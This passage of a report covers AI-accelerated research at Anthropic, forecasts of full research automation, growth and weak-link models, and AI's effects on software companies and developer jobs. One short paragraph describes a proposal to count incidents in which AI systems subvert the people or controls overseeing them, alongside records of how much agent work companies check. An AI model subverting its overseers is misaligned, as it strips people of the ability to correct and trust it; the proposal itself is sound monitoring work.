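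Anthropic came closer to measuring judgement when it compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers and found Claude's better in 64% of cases. The company also argues that this judgement may not be essential. According to The Decoder, it considers most progress between major breakthroughs to be incremental work of a kind that Claude already handles well, so acceleration could compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up would still depend on how much of the work people had to do themselves.

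### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the risks for which the company checks its models and how it will respond. The July 2026 version includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra summarises it, there are two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
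- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. But Brinsa writes that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

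By early November, Anthropic was telling investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks the company has already met.

The policy's wording leaves room for both views. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. The index estimate of 1.9 is also slightly below two. But the policy only requires that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's guess of 80% easily meets the second condition. The first is probably met too, unless Anthropic had an earlier period of progress much faster than the average METR used.

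### Forecasts of full research automation

METR's assessment surprised several forecasters. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In August, even the fastest of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November.

On 10 November the project's forecasters all moved their expected date for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. They now define it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the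 work much.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
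| Keep only the runs of the project's full model in which AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would shift more than one date. The full model also gives a later date if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

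Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's automation data in a similar way. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such projections assume that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Kwa's much slower forecast, listed in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research and development at about 2032, but it dates from February 2026, before nearly all of the Anthropic evidence discussed here.

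Outsiders would find it hard to tell when any of these forecasts had come true. A company that would prefer AI researchers to people doesn't have to say so, and may keep its staff anyway. A figure of 99% depends on how one counts tasks that did not exist before automation. The pace of progress on an agreed index is easier to check, but it does not show whether people or AI did the research.

### Better indicators

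Epoch AI designed its index partly to detect this kind of acceleration. In simulated data, the index could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Real data are noisier, as the spread of METR's estimates shows, and the index works only while benchmarks are hard enough to distinguish new models. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

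Release dates can also mislead, because a company may use a model for research for months before releasing it, or may never release it. METR therefore recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the others. Companies could publish these dates and the models' scores even if they kept the models private.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes that companies and outside organisations track how automation changes research and people's ability to oversee it. One proposed indicator is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. A rising share would suggest that companies are replacing staff time with machines, although it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Another indicator is how researchers divide their time. If they stopped writing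 code and instead checked the work of agents, this would show which tasks AI had taken over and where people had become the bottleneck.

Time records would also help settle the dispute over Kwa's analysis. The causes of an eightfold rise in code differ depending on whether researchers now spend closer to 17% or 83% of their time coding, which Anthropic could find out. The company would still need to measure how useful the code is, because time records don't show whether it was written for a valuable experiment or an unnecessary dashboard.

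Chan and colleagues also propose counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or controls overseeing them. The count would need to come with a record of how much of its agents' work each company checked, because a company that checked less would find fewer incidents.

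## Whether faster AI progress would raise economic growth

Faster AI progress would raise economic growth only if other businesses used the new systems to produce more, or if the systems made discoveries that other businesses could use. An AI company can double the pace of its research without any change in the growth of US income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for generations.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7 points. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, forecasts that the whole economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040.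 Much of the disagreement is about how well cheap AI work can make up for work that only people can now do, and how soon AI will be able to do that work too.

### How AI pays for more AI

Today's economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers. Doubling all the machines and buildings in the United States, with the same workforce, would raise output by only about a third. Once chips can do workers' jobs, investment can increase labour as well as machines, and doubling both roughly doubles output. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a model from Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 would raise growth to 30% a year for this reason alone. If the AI workers also improved technology, growth would keep accelerating.

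Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop at two scales. In a single company, better AI brings in revenue, which the company spends on chips and data to improve its next model. This already happens, because one company can buy many more chips without much affecting their price. In the whole economy, the loop is slower because AI has to raise GDP before it can pay for more investment.

Either loop could sustain acceleration without any new algorithms. Suppose that 1% more training compute makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability raises revenue by 2.5%. Each 1% of extra compute then brings in 1.25% more revenue to spend on compute, so growth speeds up. 80,000 Hours reports that AI companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. A strong enough loop would make revenue grow faster than compute, but better algorithms also contributed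 to the revenue, so these figures don't establish that the loop is that strong.

More spending also leads to better chips. Between 1971 and 2011, according to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, so each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops have higher odds, but they need new factories and power supplies, which take years to build.

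### How much automation explosive growth would take

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. In the model, AI does part of the work of producing goods and services and part of the research that improves technology, including software and chips. Growth is explosive if it keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at some date, which economists call a singularity. This happens if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

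The summary *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a threshold of only 13% if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector. A simplified calculation gives about the same figure. If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, a 1% rise in AI labour raises the labour available to each sector by f percent, and each sector in turn adds to the supply of AI labour.

| Where the extra labour works | Result | Further rise in AI labour |
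|---|---|---|
| Chip research | Each dollar buys more computing | 5f % |
| AI software research | Each chip does more work | f % |
| Goods and services | More output to spend on chips | f % |
| All other research | Higher productivity, so more output to spend on chips | 0.56f % |
| Total | | 7.56f % |

The loop sustains itself if the total is above 1%, so f has to be above 13%. The return to research is 5 for chips, based on their history since 1971, and 1 for software, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. For all other research, Jones and Tonetti use a return of a third. Dividing this by labour's share of income, about 0.6, gives 0.56, which accounts for higher productivity also leading to investment in more machines.

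The table shows why research in several sectors matters. If AI did all the software research and nothing else, the total would be exactly at the 1% threshold. If AI also did 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the total would rise to 1.33%. Davidson and colleagues simulated this combination and reached a singularity within six years. If AI only produced goods and services, it would have to do all of that work to reach the threshold. In this calculation, a task in chip research counts for five times as much as a task in production, while the researchers' summary puts the ratio at about ten.

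In the model, growth rises steeply before the threshold, and automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. But an economy that automates just over 13% of tasks might take many decades to reach the singularity, so crossing the threshold would not be noticeable.

The low threshold depends on the model's assumption that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the economy spends a fixed share of its income on each task, however cheap the task becomes. If AI did a thousand times as much work on tasks that make up 13% of costs, output would rise by a factor of about 2.5 (1000^0.13), even with no change in the other 87%. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI.

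### Weak links

A weak link is a task that limits the output of the whole process, however fast the other tasks become. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to this idea.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between tasks. Suppose it is 0.5, and split all work into tasks worth 10% of costs and tasks worth 90%. With each group's starting output set to 1, total output Y is given by:

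1/Y = 0.1/X + 0.9/Z

X is the output of the smaller group and Z that of the larger. If the smaller group becomes free and unlimited, 0.1/X falls to zero and Y becomes 1/0.9, a rise of 11%. This is Amdahl's law again, with costs in place of time. The general formula of Jones and Tonetti, for tasks worth a share s of costs, is:

output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This formula leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged, so the people and machines that did the newly free tasks stand idle. If they moved to the remaining work and did it equally well, the gain in the example would be 23%.

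| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.5 and freed workers and machines move | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. In the second column, making the first half of all tasks free doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. An economy could automate most of its work with modest results and then grow enormously as it automated the rest.

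Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. If all the tasks that software now does became free, GDP would rise by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They also consider automating half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, as a stand-in for everything a person can do at a computer. GDP would then rise by about 18% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple if σ is 0.75. If the displaced workers could move to other jobs, the 18% gain would become nearly 80%, though many office workers could not easily become electricians or nurses.

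The record of past automation supports the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If each task's share of spending had stayed fixed, as in the Cobb-Douglas form, far more income would have gone to the owners of machines. Instead, automated tasks became cheap, and most spending remained on the tasks people still did.

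The task figures are fragile, however, because Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. The figures imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, this gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

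Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. Growth could eventually reach 19% a year in this version, but takes well over a century to get close. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

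Both versions are based on history. Bayesian Investor objects that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In the faster version, machines' advantage over people grows by 9.5% a year, while the algorithmic efficiency of AI has roughly tripled each year. Efficiency is not the same as productivity at a task, but the gap between these rates is large enough that the past rate of improvement in computers may be a poor upper limit for AI.

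Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, so they disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how fast this will happen. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that AI would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth could accelerate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Better AI research does not directly produce machines that can do these tasks.

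If some tasks could never be automated, the acceleration would end, but possibly only after a very large rise in income. Suppose people always had to do the tasks that now account for 5% of costs. Making all other tasks free would raise output 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, and 3.6-fold if it were 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. A 20-fold rise spread over 20 years would mean average growth of 16% a year over that period.

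### Automation outside research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will bring much more benefit by automating ordinary work than by advancing scientific research, which leaders of AI companies often describe as the main source of benefit. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research roughly the same, so research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more machines and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

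Companies and governments spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 10% increase in all labour would raise American output by about 6%, roughly five times the effect of a 10% increase in research. A company that sells AI therefore has more to gain from automating bookkeeping, sales and customer service than from automating laboratories. Much of the benefit of research also goes to other firms, which weakens the incentive to pay for it.

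Research can still matter a great deal for growth. If AI made all research ten times as productive, and research's contribution to growth rose in proportion, annual growth would rise by 3.6 percentage points. Epoch AI accepts that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points, but thinks the same technology would add more in the rest of the economy. It also concedes that the usual figures may understate the value of research. In one set of estimates that credits research with all productivity growth, it matters about half as much as labour.

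Epoch AI also argues that the public would see waves of automation well before AI took over research. It lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and judges that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, using instruments or managing long studies. An AI system that could do all this could also do most other jobs. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take a similar position further. They left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They doubt that an intelligence explosion is plausible but expect the economy eventually to double every year or two.

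The prediction that AI would automate much of the wider economy before it sped up research looks wrong for AI research, which needs few physical tasks. METR concluded that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic considerably by October 2026, and there has been no comparable wave of automation across the economy. The prediction holds up better for medicine, energy and manufacturing, where researchers need laboratories and trials. The argument that automating ordinary work is worth more than automating research does not depend on which happens first, because total wages for ordinary work are still much larger.

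### Diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades even if its methods improve quickly. They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds: the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the diffusion of those products into everyday use. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital that wants to use it has to choose a product, connect it to patient records, test it, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

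Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar changes. They add that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine and transport, companies and regulators have good reasons to move slowly, and that much of what AI needs to learn, it can learn only through careful use in the real world. A faster research loop inside an AI company would not remove any of these delays.

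AI agents may spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can use them without rebuilding anything. 80,000 Hours suggests that digital workers could take over existing jobs, using the same emails and software as the people they replace. This would work best for jobs that people already do remotely. A bank could give an agent its overnight payment reports next week, but it would still have to decide who may approve a payment and who answers for an error. New companies could also speed up adoption by building their work around AI from the start and taking customers from older companies, even if the older companies did not change.

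The diffusion argument implies that the economy can respond only as fast as firms adopt AI, while the weak-link argument implies that its gains will be limited even after every firm has done so. Researchers can therefore use adoption data to test the diffusion argument much sooner than the weak-link argument.

### Wages and labour's share of income

If some essential work always needs people, automation tends to raise wages on average, because none of the economy's income goes to tasks that have become free. In the example where a tenth of all work becomes free, output and wages both rise by 23% if labour is the only input and workers can switch jobs. People who can't switch lose their income, while those already doing the remaining work gain more. 80,000 Hours expects an early boom in wages for this reason, including in many manual jobs.

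In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income rises towards 100% if people always have to do a few essential tasks, because machines eventually become so productive that their work costs almost nothing. If machines take over every task, labour's share falls to zero. If people's share of the tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share stays near today's level. The three paths look almost the same for decades, so a stable labour share today does not show which one the economy is on.

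*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines the case where AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute, and compute keeps growing. It separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and delivering food are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

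If all work is a bottleneck, output takes a simple form:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to reproduce all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines now add to each other's output, so adding machines can raise output without adding people. Workers earn the value of the compute their work saves. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $30 of compute to reproduce, the accountant earns $30 an hour. Employers would not pay more because they could rent chips instead, and if the wage were lower, they would compete to hire accountants. People whose work is not automated earn less than it would cost to automate that work, because otherwise companies would automate it.

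Suppose that H stays at 100 units, each unit produces one unit of output, and compute grows:

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Restrepo finds that once AI could do all the work, average wages would be higher than before, but they would stop growing with the economy, and nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of compute. This compares two long-run situations, so wages could still fall for years in between. As algorithms improved, reproducing a person's work would take less compute, which would lower the most an employer would pay for that work. This would continue until algorithmic progress stopped.

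How soon this might happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. But in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that existing chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million workers with the abilities of GPT-5. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would then require only a 35-fold increase in compute, or about three years of growth at the recent pace. Those AI workers could do only some of a person's tasks, so the 35-fold figure does not predict when labour's share would collapse.

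By Todd's figures, compute is also priced far below labour. Renting an Nvidia H100, a leading chip, cost about $2 an hour, and one chip could run about ten such workers. If they became full substitutes for office staff, buyers would bid up the price of chips. The price had been falling by about 30% a year but then rose by 30% in four months. Todd saw the rise as a possible early sign of this bidding, though a temporary surge in demand for coding agents could also explain it.

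Restrepo finds no singularity, even when AI does all the research, because technology and output grow only as fast as compute allows, and he takes the growth of compute as given. Davidson and colleagues assume that output can fund more chips and that AI can design better ones, so growth in their model can become explosive. The two results are compatible, and they show that explosive growth depends more on this feedback from output and AI into hardware than on whether AI can do everyone's job.

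### What the data show so far

Most firms have adopted AI without seeing much effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during that time, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

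The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The productivity forecast is about half a percentage point a year, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to 30% growth. It may already be too low, because Yotzov and colleagues first published it in February 2026, before most of that year's improvement in agents. Executives can also misjudge how a technology will affect their own business.

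A later American survey of 734 executives also found wide but shallow use, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions to AI products (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reported gains in labour productivity that were largest in finance and high-skill services. The executives reported higher productivity, but revenue had not yet risen to match, probably because it takes time to follow. Economists saw a similar "productivity paradox" with earlier technologies such as computers, but firms that adopted those technologies invested heavily in equipment, which the typical firm now does not.

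This pattern gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because a firm that only buys subscriptions has probably not yet reorganised its work, which is the slow part of diffusion. The pattern could also mean that AI needs less investment from its users than earlier technologies did, because AI companies and cloud providers buy the equipment.

The AI industry itself, by contrast, is growing fast. By Todd's count, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. The company-level loop is therefore clearly running. Todd warned that the faster revenue growth came mainly from Anthropic, whose growth might slow once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

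AI revenue can't keep growing at such rates for long unless AI becomes a large part of the economy, which would show up in GDP. An industry with sales of $100 billion that grew 4.7-fold a year would have sales greater than American GDP in under four years. While AI is still a small part of the economy, its revenue is an imperfect guide to economic growth, because a company may buy AI in place of other software, or pay for it before working out how to use it.

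National productivity statistics are too coarse to show yet whether AI is raising growth. An extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would make a large difference over a decade, but the rate often varies by more than that from one year to the next. Building data centres also adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody later uses the chips productively. Faster GDP growth during an investment boom would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made the economy more productive. A lasting rise in output per hour in industries that use AI but do not build it would be better evidence.

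An effect could appear in the rate of discovery before it appears in GDP. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, METR, 2026) plots public records of discoveries up to August. The discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but improvements to algorithms had not accelerated dramatically. The finding on mathematics is already out of date, because AI systems proved several famous results that autumn. The records also omit discoveries that AI companies keep private, which probably include many of their best algorithms.

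Ordinary academic papers show less change. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and errors in theorems had not become rarer. These counts do not measure how important a result is, and the data end in June 2026.

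Discovery has sped up most where a computer can check the answer, such as a proof or a working attack on a program. We would expect this from Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials and a new battery through years of testing, so faster discovery in these fields would take much longer to raise growth.

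## Cheaper software, software companies and technical jobs

AI has changed little at most firms so far, but agents already do much of the programming in some parts of the software industry. As programming gets cheaper, each program takes less of developers' time, but customers order more programs. Developer employment rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

### Demand for software and for developers

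The elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If it is 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1.5%. Suppose that developers become a times as productive and that competition forces sellers to cut prices in step, to 1/a of the old level. Customers then buy a^ε times as much software, and each unit takes 1/a as much labour:

employment after / employment before = a^ε × 1/a = a^(ε−1)

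If productivity triples and ε is 0.5, employment falls by 42%, to 3^(−0.5), or 0.58, times its old level. If ε is 1.5, employment rises by 73%, to 3^0.5, or 1.73, times its old level. If ε is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on the elasticity of demand for its output.

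The price elasticity of demand probably varies a lot between kinds of software. A company needs only one payroll system and won't buy more if the price falls. But a bakery that wouldn't pay $50,000 for a delivery-planning program might well pay $500.

The table shows what happens when productivity triples, including two cases in which the formula fails.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
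| Employment if prices fall in step | −42% | 0% | +73% | +200% |
| Employment if programming is only half of the price | −59% | −50% | −39% | −25% |
| Employment if agents do all the extra work alone | −67% | −67% | −67% | −67% |

The second row includes the other things a customer pays for, such as sales staff, support and servers. If programming makes up half of the price, tripling productivity cuts the price by only a third. Demand must then be far more elastic, with ε at about 2.7, to keep employment unchanged.

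The last row matters more as agents improve. The formula assumes that each additional program still needs a third as much human work as before. If agents can build the additional programs alone, new demand creates no work for developers, who are left with a third of their old hours on the programs that customers were already buying. Between these two cases, with ε at 1.5, customers want 4.2 extra units of software for each unit they used to buy, and people would have to help build about 48% of those extra units to keep employment unchanged.

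A threefold gain may also be too high. Technical workers told METR that AI tripled their speed, but they estimated that it multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. With a gain of 1.5 times, employment would fall by 18% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 22% at an elasticity of 1.5.

The two effects also take different amounts of time. A company can stop hiring this quarter, but the bakery may need years to realise it could have its own program. Developer employment could therefore fall at first even if demand for software is elastic.

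### Products that become cheap to rewrite

Many software companies have been safe from competition partly because their products were expensive to rewrite. Suppose a company sells an accounting program to 20,000 businesses for $3,000 a year each, and a rival would have to spend $100 million to build an equivalent. If the rival charged half as much and won a tenth of the customers, it would take in $3 million a year. Ignoring running costs, it would need about 33 years to recover the $100 million, but only eight months if AI agents cut the cost of building the program to $2 million. Several rivals might then enter and push the price down towards the cost of running and supporting the program.

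AI agents could make it worthwhile for large customers to build software they now buy. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for a program that keeps its customer records. A replacement would cost $10 million to build and $800,000 a year to maintain, so the bank would save $200,000 a year and take 50 years to recover its investment. With agents, the replacement might cost only $500,000 to build. The bank would then break even in two and a half years if maintenance costs stayed the same, or in ten months if they halved. But maintenance costs may fall much less than the cost of writing code, because the bank still has to check changes and answer for errors.

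Software as a service (SaaS) companies rent out software over the internet, often for a monthly fee per employee. If a customer's AI agents do work that its staff used to do, the customer needs fewer subscriptions even if it keeps the same software.

### The 2026 fall in software shares

Investors worried about this in early 2026. The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26% between late January and its April low, a drop traders called the "SaaSpocalypse" (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, Reuters). The selling sped up after Anthropic released tools for complex legal, sales and marketing tasks (Herbert, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, *Financial Times*, in Arabic translation). Companies that rent out software did worse than the rest, and by 9 April an index of their shares had lost almost 40%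 since the start of the year (*Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'*, 2026, Bloomberg).

Share prices can fall this much without investors expecting the industry to collapse. In a standard valuation formula, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. If they require 10% and lower their forecast of long-run growth from 6% to 4.6%, the share loses 26% of its value.

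Most of the loss was temporary. The index began to recover in late June and was up 5% for the year by 6 October. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth for 2026 from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. By late November, after a wider fall in technology shares, software was slightly down for the year.

Individual companies differed widely from the average. Herbert reported that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, and Adobe, which makes design software, had each lost more than 30% since January. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58%. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89%, as customers spent more on protection against attacks that use AI.

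Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which changed twice within a year. Spending is more direct evidence. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide software spending would reach $1.43 trillion in 2026, 14.7% more than in 2025. But by one analysis, about nine percentage points of that growth came from higher prices for existing software, so the amount of software customers bought grew much more slowly than spending. The higher prices also mean that sellers of existing products had not yet passed on any savings from cheaper programming, so the fall in prices that is supposed to create work for developers had hardly begun for those products.

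Few large firms seem to have replaced their software suppliers so far. The best-known exception is the payments company Klarna, which dropped Salesforce and the personnel software supplier Workday and moved to its own AI-assisted system. In February, the investor Paul Wick told S&P Global that he saw no real sign of corporations abandoning large suppliers for AI-written tools of their own. Rebecca Wettemann, who heads the research firm Valoir, told Reuters in October that the change had come much more slowly than some people on Wall Street expected. These are the impressions of industry observers, and a count of cancelled contracts would be stronger evidence. Even that count could lag, because contracts often run for several years and firms might not cancel until well after agents can replace the software.

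Dubach cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the market for application software will reach $780 billion by 2030, with agents making up more than 60% of it. How well existing software companies do in that market depends on whether customers buy agents from them or from AI companies. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects software companies to face their real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres may make AI coding a larger threat.

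### AI-written clones and copyright

Agents can copy office software much as they rebuilt video games, by checking their work against the original. An agent building a word processor can open thousands of documents in both its own version and the established one, compare the pages, and revise its version until they match. In October, Koebler reported that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared, and that their copyright status was unclear.

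Copyright protects the code that programmers write and creative elements such as icons, but not the idea of a spreadsheet or the functions a program performs. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in SAS Institute v World Programming (2012) that copyright does not protect a program's functionality. In 2021, the US Supreme Court found that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code, which it had copied so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing software for Android phones.

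The legal risk therefore depends on how the agents made the clone. If they translated the original machine code into new source code, as in the game projects, the owner could argue that the result is a copy or an adaptation. If they worked only from the program's visible behaviour, the owner has a weaker case. Companies that clone software traditionally use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and describes in writing what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original's code writes the new program.

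Even a careful cloner might struggle to show that the second team was "clean", because it is hard to prove that an AI model has never seen the original code. Its training data may include leaked or published parts of that code, and AI companies rarely disclose what they trained on. The customer's licence may also forbid studying the program in order to copy it, and patents and trademarks can apply even where copyright does not.

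American courts require a human author for copyright, so if agents wrote a clone with no creative contribution from people, competitors might be free to copy it in turn. A company that sells such a clone would need some other advantage to keep its customers.

### What still protects a software company

Ben Preston of the investment firm Orbis told Herbert that some software companies face real disruption, while others have private data, established customer relationships and specialist knowledge that AI can't easily imitate. For example, a clone of a program that detects payment fraud is of little use without the private records of past fraud that the original was trained on.

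Distribution also favors established companies. Microsoft can add a feature to a product that millions of people have already installed, while the maker of an equally good clone has to persuade each customer to try it. Established companies also benefit because customers who switch have to retrain staff, move old records and reconnect other systems. Agents may weaken this second advantage, because they can write the programs that convert the records and connect the systems.

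Customers also pay for someone to take responsibility. If a payroll program miscalculates taxes, the employer wants a supplier that will correct the error, explain it to the tax authority and perhaps pay compensation. A bank may need evidence that its supplier has passed security audits. A cheap clone from an unknown developer offers none of this, and a company that builds its own tools bears the whole risk.

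None of these advantages is enough by itself. Intuit has a large customer base and holds the financial records of many households and small businesses, but its shares fell by more than half. Private data protects a company less when customers can give it to a competitor, and investors may think that an AI assistant with access to the same documents could do people's taxes without Intuit's software.

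### Young workers in exposed jobs

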